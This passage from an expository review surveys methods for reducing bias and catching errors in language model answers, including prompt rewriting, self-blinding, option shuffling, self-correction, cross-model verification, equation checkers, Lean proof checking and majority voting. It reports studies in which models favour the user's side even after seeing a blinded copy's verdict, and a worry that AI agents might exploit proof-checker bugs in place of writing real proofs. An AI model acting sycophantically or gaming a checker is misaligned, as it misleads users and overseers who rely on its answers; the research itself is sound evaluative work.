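The new prompt then goes back to step 1, because one rewrite may miss something. In one example, the model had to decide whether a sentence about trade deficits described an expansionary or a contractionary phenomenon. Lyu and colleagues added claims that the answer to 70% of the questions was "expansionary", that the model would be punished only for wrongly answering "contractionary", and that most people chose "expansionary". A single rewrite removed the 70% claim and told the model not to fear punishment, but it left in the majority opinion, and the model still answered wrongly. The repeated procedure removed all three claims, and the model answered correctly.

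They compared the procedure to a one-line warning, "Be mindful of not being biased by cognitive bias", and to a single rewrite. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 biomedical questions in each condition.

| Planted material | No safeguard | Warning | One rewrite | Repeated procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70% of answers are B" | 62% | 69% | 90% | 90% |
| "Most people think B" | 63% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
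| Punishment for wrongly choosing A | 4% | 14% | 90% | 90% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 77% | 88% |

The warning worked well against the supposed majority, as Sumita and colleagues also found, but was useless against the three claims together. The rewrites did much better, and repeating them mattered mainly when there was more than one claim to remove. Weaker models needed the repetition more. Limiting GPT-3.5 to one round halved accuracy on the prompts with all three claims, from 71% to 35%.

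Although this method is a series of instructions, it works by withholding information. The model first identifies and deletes sentences that might bias it, then answers the question from the remaining prompt. The method therefore depends on how well the model can identify those sentences. This was easy here because the planted sentences were separate from the question and resembled textbook examples of bias. They also always pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting them could only help. In ordinary use, a model might delete a sentence it needs to answer correctly.

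### Asking for several estimates

Another instruction is to give a range of estimates instead of one, in the hope that their average will be better. Jhang tested this on five models in six configurations (Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared twice, with low and high reasoning settings). Each model gave five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and Jhang took the weighted average. One question described a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the single estimate.

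Asking for five estimates had inconsistent effects across models. At least six of the eleven preregistered tests that confirmed the direction of an effect compared different versions of a question in the ordinary single-answer format, so they are not evidence about asking for five estimates. Only one effect, a 10.7-point increase in gpt-oss-120b's error, was clearly above Jhang's preset minimum of 5 points. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points. Asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

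One reason to expect little is that five estimates in one response are not independent. A model writes each piece of text on the basis of everything before it, so it produces the second estimate with the first already in view. If *k* estimates have equally variable errors, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, then

variance of the average = variance of one estimate × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

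Averaging five independent estimates (*r* = 0) reduces the variance to 20% of that of a single estimate. If the correlation *r* between estimates is 0.9, the variance falls only to 92%. Collecting the five estimates in separate conversations would lower the correlation, but would not remove the bias from an anchor that appears in all of them.

Jhang then ran a follow-up on four models to find the cause of the harm. On problems that required updating a probability, the average error was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for five, and 10.5 for five with weights. Ignoring the weights when averaging the last set made a difference of only 0.05 points, so the request for weights did its harm by changing the estimates themselves. That request accounts for about half of the added error, and asking for five estimates accounts for the rest. But on problems that tested framing, five unweighted estimates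 almost eliminated the error. Telling the model to work through the arithmetic did best on both kinds of problem, with an average error of 0.8 points on the first and zero on the second. These problems have exact answers that a model can calculate, so the same instruction may help less with a judgment such as whether to hire someone.

### Can a model ignore what it has read?

Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard something they have heard. A model can similarly be told to ignore a detail, or to answer as though it had never seen it. With a model, researchers can check whether this works by asking the same question of a copy that hasn't seen the detail.

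Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" was always good for the person concerned. Each decision appeared in eight versions, covering two genders and four races, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither and used "they". They measured each answer as the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

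The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the blinded ones.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know race or gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Yet the instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, and with the redacted version they were no longer detectable. Both can happen if an instruction pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. Suppose the log-odds of approving a loan are 1.0 when the model is blinded to gender, but 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men when it isn't. If an instruction changes both to 4.0, the gap disappears, but the model is far more lenient with everyone than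 when blinded.

The average also hides cases where the bias changed direction. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when it had to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

These distances probably exaggerate the practical effect. Raising the probability of "yes" from 99% to 99.99% is a distance of 4.6, but it would almost never change the decision. Some of the added distance may also come just from the extra text in the prompt. Still, a model that could accurately imagine not knowing something should have moved toward the blinded answers, and neither model did.

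Both models are old, but newer ones have trouble with a similar task. Jhang described everyday situations to models and asked how likely a particular outcome was. In another version, the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened and told the model to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate the probability they would have given it beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead gave it slightly lower probabilities than when they hadn't been told it had happened. They may have over-corrected, although Jhang could not rule out other causes, such as the wording of the question.

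### Self-blinding

Since a model can't reliably imagine being blind, Christian and Mazor let it consult a copy that is. Self-blinding works as follows:

1. The model receives the full question, along with a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy cannot see the conversation.
2. The model rewrites the question without the biasing detail and sends it to the copy.
3. The copy answers.
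4. The model reads this answer and gives its own, which may agree with the copy's or overrule it.

The models ran the procedure badly when left to do it themselves. In the decisions involving race and gender, they almost never called the copy when they had no prompt to correct for bias or were only told not to discriminate. Telling them to ignore race and gender raised the rate to 30% for Qwen and 24% for GPT-4.1. Even then, many of the rewritten questions revealed the person's gender, with gendered pronouns left in a third of GPT-4.1's and more than three-quarters of Qwen's. Sometimes a model sent the details of the case but left out the question, which the copy could not remember.

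Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted questions themselves and tested only the last step, in which the model decides what to do with the copy's answer.

**Discrimination.** Both models usually followed the blinded copy's answer when they could see it. Under all three instructions (not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, and to decide as if they did not know them), their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no safeguard, and no longer showed a statistically significant bias for or against any group.

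**Sycophancy.** The biasing information here was which party in a dispute was the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as flatmates disagreeing about washing up, and always gave the model both sides in full. They varied only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side". Labeling a position as the user's own raised support for it by 16.1 on the log-odds scale for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. Instructions barely helped Qwen, whose bias stayed above 11. They reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6, with one exception: telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, by 5.9.

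The blinded version labelled the parties with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Qwen followed its copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. Sycophancy fell well below the level any instruction had achieved but did not disappear. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and in 76% when it didn't.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they sided with the user after seeing the verdict of a copy of themselves that didn't know who the user was. A simpler explanation is that the label "my side", which was still in the prompt, may have kept influencing the model as before, with the copy's verdict usually outweighing it. Either way, a designer can remove the remaining bias by using the copy's answer as the final answer.

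A blinded copy of a model isn't influenced by the detail withheld from it, but it has the same parameters as the original and therefore all the same other faults. If the original is too willing to approve loans to everyone, the copy will be too. Blinding also fails if other details reveal the hidden one. Christian and Mazor adapted a dataset that states race and gender outright in one part and implies them through names in another. They used only the first part, where redaction is simple. A real job application might also mention a women's college or a year of military service, and someone would have to decide whether to remove those too.

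### Shuffling and swapping the options

A designer cannot withhold the order of options from a model, because the model has to read them in some order. The designer can instead shuffle the options so that their order is uninformative, or ask the question in several orders and combine the answers.

Shuffling the options once turns position bias into noise. Across many questions, no option gains from its position, but on any one question the option that happens to come first still has an advantage. Asking in both orders can remove that advantage from each question. Suppose the difference in quality between two answers shifts a judge's log-odds toward answer A by *d*, and coming first shifts them by *b* toward whichever answer is first. The log-odds for A are then *d* + *b* when A comes first and *d* − *b* when it comes second, so the average is *d*. The bias cancels exactly only if *b* is the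 same in both orders. Asking in both orders also takes twice as much computation, and trying every order quickly becomes impractical as options are added, since four options have 24 possible orders.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measured the effect of shuffling on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They measured how unevenly Claude 3 Haiku chose among the four answer positions using KL divergence, which is zero if the model chooses each equally often. Shuffling reduced it from 0.0191 to 0.0033. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.6%, but some of the original accuracy was probably luck. When they put the right answers only in positions that the model seldom chose, accuracy dropped from 67% to 53%.

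Shuffling the options and also removing their labels reduced the unevenness to 0.0018. But accuracy fell to 23.8%, about what guessing would give, and random guesses would also be spread evenly over the positions.

### When the biasing detail is also evidence

Withholding a detail is right only if it should have no influence on the answer. The order of the options clearly should have none, nor should a number from a random-number generator. But if the same number comes from a reliable source, as in one of Jhang's conditions, withholding it deprives the model of useful information. The sentences that Lyu and colleagues planted would also have been evidence if they were true. If 70% of the answers really are B, someone who doesn't know the answer should lean toward B.

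Christian and Mazor dropped age from their experiment because they could not separate legitimate uses of it from discrimination. The original dataset also varied people's ages, from 20 to 100, and one of its decisions was whether to accept a military recruit. American law limits the age of recruits, so a model that could not see the applicant's age could not apply the law. Christian and Mazor also point out that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone. For example, a year-long gap in an applicant's career may look like a lack of commitment to a reader who doesn't know about a maternity leave.

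In such cases a designer can have the model answer without the detail first, then show it the detail and let it revise the answer, giving a reason for any change. Self-blinding already works this way, and it leaves a written record of what the copy saw, what it answered and whether the model overruled it. The final answer can still be biased, as GPT-4.1's treatment of users shows, but a reviewer can see how much the detail changed the answer and judge whether the model gave a good reason for the change.

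## When does checking an answer catch the error?

A check is useful only if it treats right and wrong answers differently. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects answers at random adds nothing. A model can review its own work (self-checking), or a second model can review it. Either reviewer can judge the finished answer as a whole or go through the reasoning step by step. For some tasks, an ordinary program can do the checking, for instance by calculating both sides of an equation, so the verdict doesn't depend on any language model's judgment.

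### Asking a model to correct itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. They did not tell the models whether their first answers were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
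|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | School mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

Some of these changes are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task, so its first drop in mathematics amounts to eight questions. But noise can't explain the large drops, because it would correct about as many answers as it spoiled. The request for a review probably biased the models. Several options sound plausible in the common-sense questions, so a model asked to find problems with one may switch to another.

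Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but Huang and colleagues traced much of that success to the experimenters' use of the answer key. The experimenters stopped the procedure as soon as the model answered correctly, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have raised it to about 88%, because each question has five options, and trying two of the four remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers.

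Another earlier result depended on a weak first prompt. On a test of writing under constraints, self-correction improved the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

### What changed with reasoning models

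Newer reasoning models check their work without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". Such phrases appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Much of this checking changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a chain of thought with the final one, across eight models. Whether the final answer was right depended mostly on whether the first one was. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where mistakes are more likely. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that reflection removed only a very small share of the errors in long reasoning. When a model went on to a second or third solution, its reflections became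 rarer and shallower. If a prompt pointed out an error in one of these later solutions, the model often only appeared to correct it or refused to do so.

Comparing a model's first and final answers misses any mistake it fixes before reaching the first one. Reasoning models may therefore correct many small mistakes while reasoning, yet rarely abandon an answer once they have one.

The errors a model still makes may also be the ones it is least likely to catch. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper suggests this is because stronger models make "deeper" errors. A strong model makes fewer of the careless slips that a second look can catch, so a larger share of its errors comes from something it consistently gets wrong and will probably get wrong again when it checks.

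### The self-correction blind spot

Models often fail to correct an error in their own text but correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot. Tsui measured it by planting the same error either at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message. When its reply already contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, one model ended the reply without comment. When the user made the claim, the model explained that the answer was 2.

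The blind spot is the share of correction that disappears when the error is the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal error) / (accuracy after external error)

The blind spot is the proportion by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The planted errors included both wrong answers to trivial questions and mistakes that models had made in long mathematical solutions. Since the models could correct the errors in a user's message, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

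Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the planted errors without "Wait" and 87% with it, slightly more than the 84% it recovered from with reasoning switched on. These tests always placed "Wait" after an error, so they don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer.

The 64.5% figure also applies only to planted errors. The model would not have made most of these itself, so it has the knowledge to correct them. Tsui collected errors that models had made and failed to notice, then presented them to the same models as the user's errors. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps a model catch some of its real errors, but the model usually repeats its mistake even when the text is attributed to the user.

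### Why models have the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use in training. People who write model answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. In four of the common training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on". The typical example contained 30 such phrases in one set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Retraining a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason already had little or no blind spot.

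Tsui also compared two small models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) when an error was their own and when the same error was the user's. The difference was similar across tasks. Shifting the activations toward the "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, which suggests that how the models internally represent who wrote a text affects whether they correct it. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work another way.

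Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the effect of authorship more directly. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the model's stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning. It flagged 60% when they also appeared in a user message, 87% when they appeared in memory, and only 3% when they appeared as calculator output. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective label raised the flagging rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two showed no reliable increase. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

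Repeating a claim also singles it out, which may help as much as changing its author. Chen and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, by marking the claim with brackets or tags without changing its author. The marking accounted for part of the increase, and the change of author accounted for the rest.

Relabelling made the errors visible but did not make the final answers more accurate. The models had often worked out the right answer anyway, without pointing out the false claim. Making the errors visible is still useful to a person who reads the reasoning or to a second program that relies on one of its steps.

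Having the model review its work in a new conversation is a simple way to change the apparent author. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this because the work then reaches the reviewer as external input, although the paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly. But the reviewer still has the model's other faults, as does Christian and Mazor's blinded copy.

### Verifier gain

Whether a verifier is worth using depends on how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the model answering the questions (the solver) is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. The table shows what happens to 100 answers if the verifier accepts 30% or 60% of the wrong ones.

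| | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Accepts 60% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 24 |
| All answers accepted | 66 | 78 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 69% |
| Verifier gain | 22 points | 9 points |

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as follows:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

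The gain falls to zero if the verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, in this case 90% of both.

A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can be misleading. If the solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is 95% accurate, but its gain is zero. The first verifier in the table would be only 89% accurate on this solver's answers, because it would reject many right ones. But 98% of the answers it accepted would be right, a gain of about 3 points.

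The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this estimate on 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more.

But repeated attempts only help if some of them are right. The 60% solver might always get the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. If the verifier has a fresh 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer, then for each of those 40 questions it has a 97% chance of accepting one within ten attempts. Accuracy then stays at about 60%, despite the calculated gain of 22 points. If the solver instead had a 60% chance of being right on every question, accuracy would reach the full 82%. Verification with repeated attempts therefore removes noise much more easily than bias. When an error is systematic, it is better to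 leave the rejected question unanswered or pass it to someone else than to retry. Of the 66 answers the verifier accepts the first time, 82% are still right.

### Checking by another model

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain, the improvement from checking answers, with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They compared self-checking with checking by another model from the same family, such as a larger Qwen3 model, and by a model from a different family. Verifier gain was smallest for self-checking and largest for checking across families. Models that were better at solving problems were not better at improving their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

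Part of the difference may be that strong solvers have less room to improve. A solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, and a strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver. But this limit doesn't apply to the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers, which also rose in self-checking.

The verifiers seem to have accepted wrong answers because those answers resembled their own. Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar each pair of models was. The more similar a verifier's solutions were to the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. When the two models came from different families, greater similarity clearly reduced the gain from verification.

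They compare this to people's tendency to rate themselves too highly, and researchers often call the equivalent in models self-preference. But the correlation doesn't show that the verifier prefers its own way of writing. Two models that learned the same false fact would write similar solutions and accept the same wrong answer, even if neither preferred its own style. Hiding or changing the style would help with self-preference but not with a shared false belief. A verifier from another model family helps with both to the extent that its errors differ from the solver's, but models from different families also share errors, which limits voting among several models too.

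Training models to reason improved Qwen3's accuracy as a solver by 35.4% on average and made the models much better at checking answers from other model families. But it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and reduced the gain from self-checking. One reason may be that these models already check their work while solving, so their final answers have in effect already passed the same check.

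The gains also depended on the type of task. They were largest for mathematical word problems, competition mathematics, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle. A Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, because the verifier only has to look for repeated digits. The gains were smaller on questions of general knowledge, social science and natural science. To check a claim about a chemical reaction, the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver, and if it learned from the same sources, it will have the same gaps.

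The largest of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of the gains are probably out of date. The preference for a checker from a different model family should stay valid longer, because its advantage grew as the models improved.

### Checking one step at a time

A verdict of "wrong" on a long solution gives the model little to work with. It still has to find the mistake, and if it starts again it may lose the parts that were right. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, therefore had models write their reasoning as separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction. The procedure then runs as follows:

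1. The model, or an outside source, decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the procedure stops.
2. The model reads its numbered steps and picks the first one that does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps.
3. The program deletes that step and everything after it.
4. The model continues from the last good step, and the new answer goes back to step 1.

The experiments covered eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When an outside source with the answer key did the first stage of the procedure, results improved by 15% to 31%, depending on the model. Part of that gain is guaranteed because, as in the early self-correction studies, the source keeps the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. A more informative comparison applied the same procedure and answer key to ordinary continuous reasoning, where the model had to quote the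 faulty passage. Models corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions when the reasoning was divided into steps.

Success depended on finding the first error. If the model cut its reasoning before that error, its next attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as when it left the error in. Models cut early enough in 36% to 90% of cases when their reasoning was divided into separate steps, compared with 17% to 67% when it was continuous, and the larger models did best. Samanta and colleagues had no definitive record of where the errors were, so they relied on three Claude models, which agreed unanimously on 68% of solutions.

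Results were much weaker without the answer key. The models noticed about three-quarters of their wrong answers but also flagged about a quarter of their right ones. They repaired 10.8% of the answers that were initially wrong and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 would therefore repair about four and spoil about two. If the same rates applied to every model, any model with an initial accuracy above about 73% would spoil more answers than it repaired. Repeated checking made this problem worse, because models became less able to recognise a right answer the more times they checked it.

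Checking caught slightly more errors when the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations its solution relied on, answered them without the solution in view, and compared the results, rather than rereading the solution and judging it. The share of wrong answers caught rose from 55% to 59%, and the model didn't flag more right ones. This method is a form of withholding, and it still missed 41% of wrong answers even though the model couldn't see its solution while answering the questions.

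### Checking equations with a program

A program can check some steps without any such judgment. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) ran a checker while a model solved problems in symbolic mathematics. The checker substitutes numbers for the variables in each equation as the model completes it, then compares the two sides. If they differ, the checker stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty line and adds a message such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", along with the two values. The model then has to work out what went wrong.

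They tried this on 2,700 problems, five times each.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text, whereas a second attempt at each problem would have doubled the amount. Each check took about a fortieth of a second on an ordinary processor. The improvement came entirely from answers in which the checker found a fault, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

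About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net improvement came from problems that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. Most of the error the checker removed was therefore noise, meaning occasional slips on problems the model was able to solve.

The checker's independence limits what it can catch. It checks each equation without reading the problem or the earlier steps, so it can't detect a misreading, a bad strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. It also skips anything written in prose. Suppose a problem gives a circle's diameter as 6, and the model mistakes this for the radius. The area should be 9π, but the model writes π × 6² = 36π, which passes because the equation is true. A model that made the same misreading every time would pass every time, and someone who knew only that a program had verified the calculation might trust the wrong answer more as a result.

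### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can check an entire argument. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

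On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read and check. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, had confirmed four things:

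1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Mathlib already contained one, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The theorem it proves is Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers accepted the raw steps.

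Lean's kernel only applies fixed rules, so it doesn't share Claude's habits. A language model reviewing the proof might accept a step because it looked like a familiar argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, each compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumptions. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of models that helped find the proof, but the verdict came from the checkers rather than from Claude, and anyone could run them again.

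A kernel can still have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and exposed several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. One defence is to use several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that no bug appears in all of them. Another is to prove that a checker is sound. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

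None of these programs can check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is to let *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, but that makes the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

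People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 have theorems with accompanying Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might assume so. One of the papers claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

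Reading the statement can itself be hard. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and in mid-November Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because Mathlib already had the definitions. Rubinstein reproduced the five main theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. A number theorist can therefore check what the result means without reading the 17 million lines that prove it.

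## How much do more samples and more models help?

When no program can check an answer, a simple alternative is to collect several answers and choose the most common one, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. *Self-consistency* does this with one model, which answers the same question many times and writes a new chain of thought each time. Each final answer counts as a vote. A panel instead takes one vote from each of several models.

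Although people call this majority voting, the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will win given enough samples. But if 40% of the model's attempts end in the same wrong answer, that answer will probably win, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

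### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, independently of the others. The majority of an odd number of voters is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

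If nine voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever five or more of them are. Adding the probabilities of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right votes gives

0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

Twenty-five such voters would be right about 98% of the time.

This result depends heavily on the voters' errors being independent. Suppose instead that 20% of the questions are misleading, and that each voter gets only 10% of those right but 85% of the rest. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority vote of nine is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is about 80% instead of 90%. A thousand voters would also score 80%. Looking for narrow majorities wouldn't identify these errors, because the majority is on average slightly larger on the misleading questions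 than on the others.

Averaging numerical estimates also leaves their shared bias in place. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that taking the median or a trimmed mean does too. They measured this shared error with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Fifteen open models answered 529 problems in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The error was the distance from the truth in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of 1. Using 30 copies instead of one reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's estimates had been unbiased on every problem, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Different models also shared errors. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around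 two million. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with long reasoning switched off, so stronger models may share less of their error.

### Many samples from one model

Self-consistency works best on problems that a model can solve but often gets wrong through a slip. In an early test that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites, 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Newer models have less to gain. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) notes that a model that already solves 98% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 needs only one sample for most of them. A method called Adaptive-Consistency stops sampling once the answers converge, which cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%.

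Voting can make a right answer less likely on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting made a right answer less likely on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time and usually picks the same wrong option, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by up to 20 points. The gain can be as large as 50 points when the model is right 50% of the time and its errors are spread over the other options. Voting therefore still makes sense for someone who cares about average accuracy, but here a gain of three or four points took 64 times as much computation.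 Bahuguna also tried voting only where it seemed likely to help, based on agreement among the first few samples or the model's confidence. Neither version was noticeably more accurate than voting on every question.

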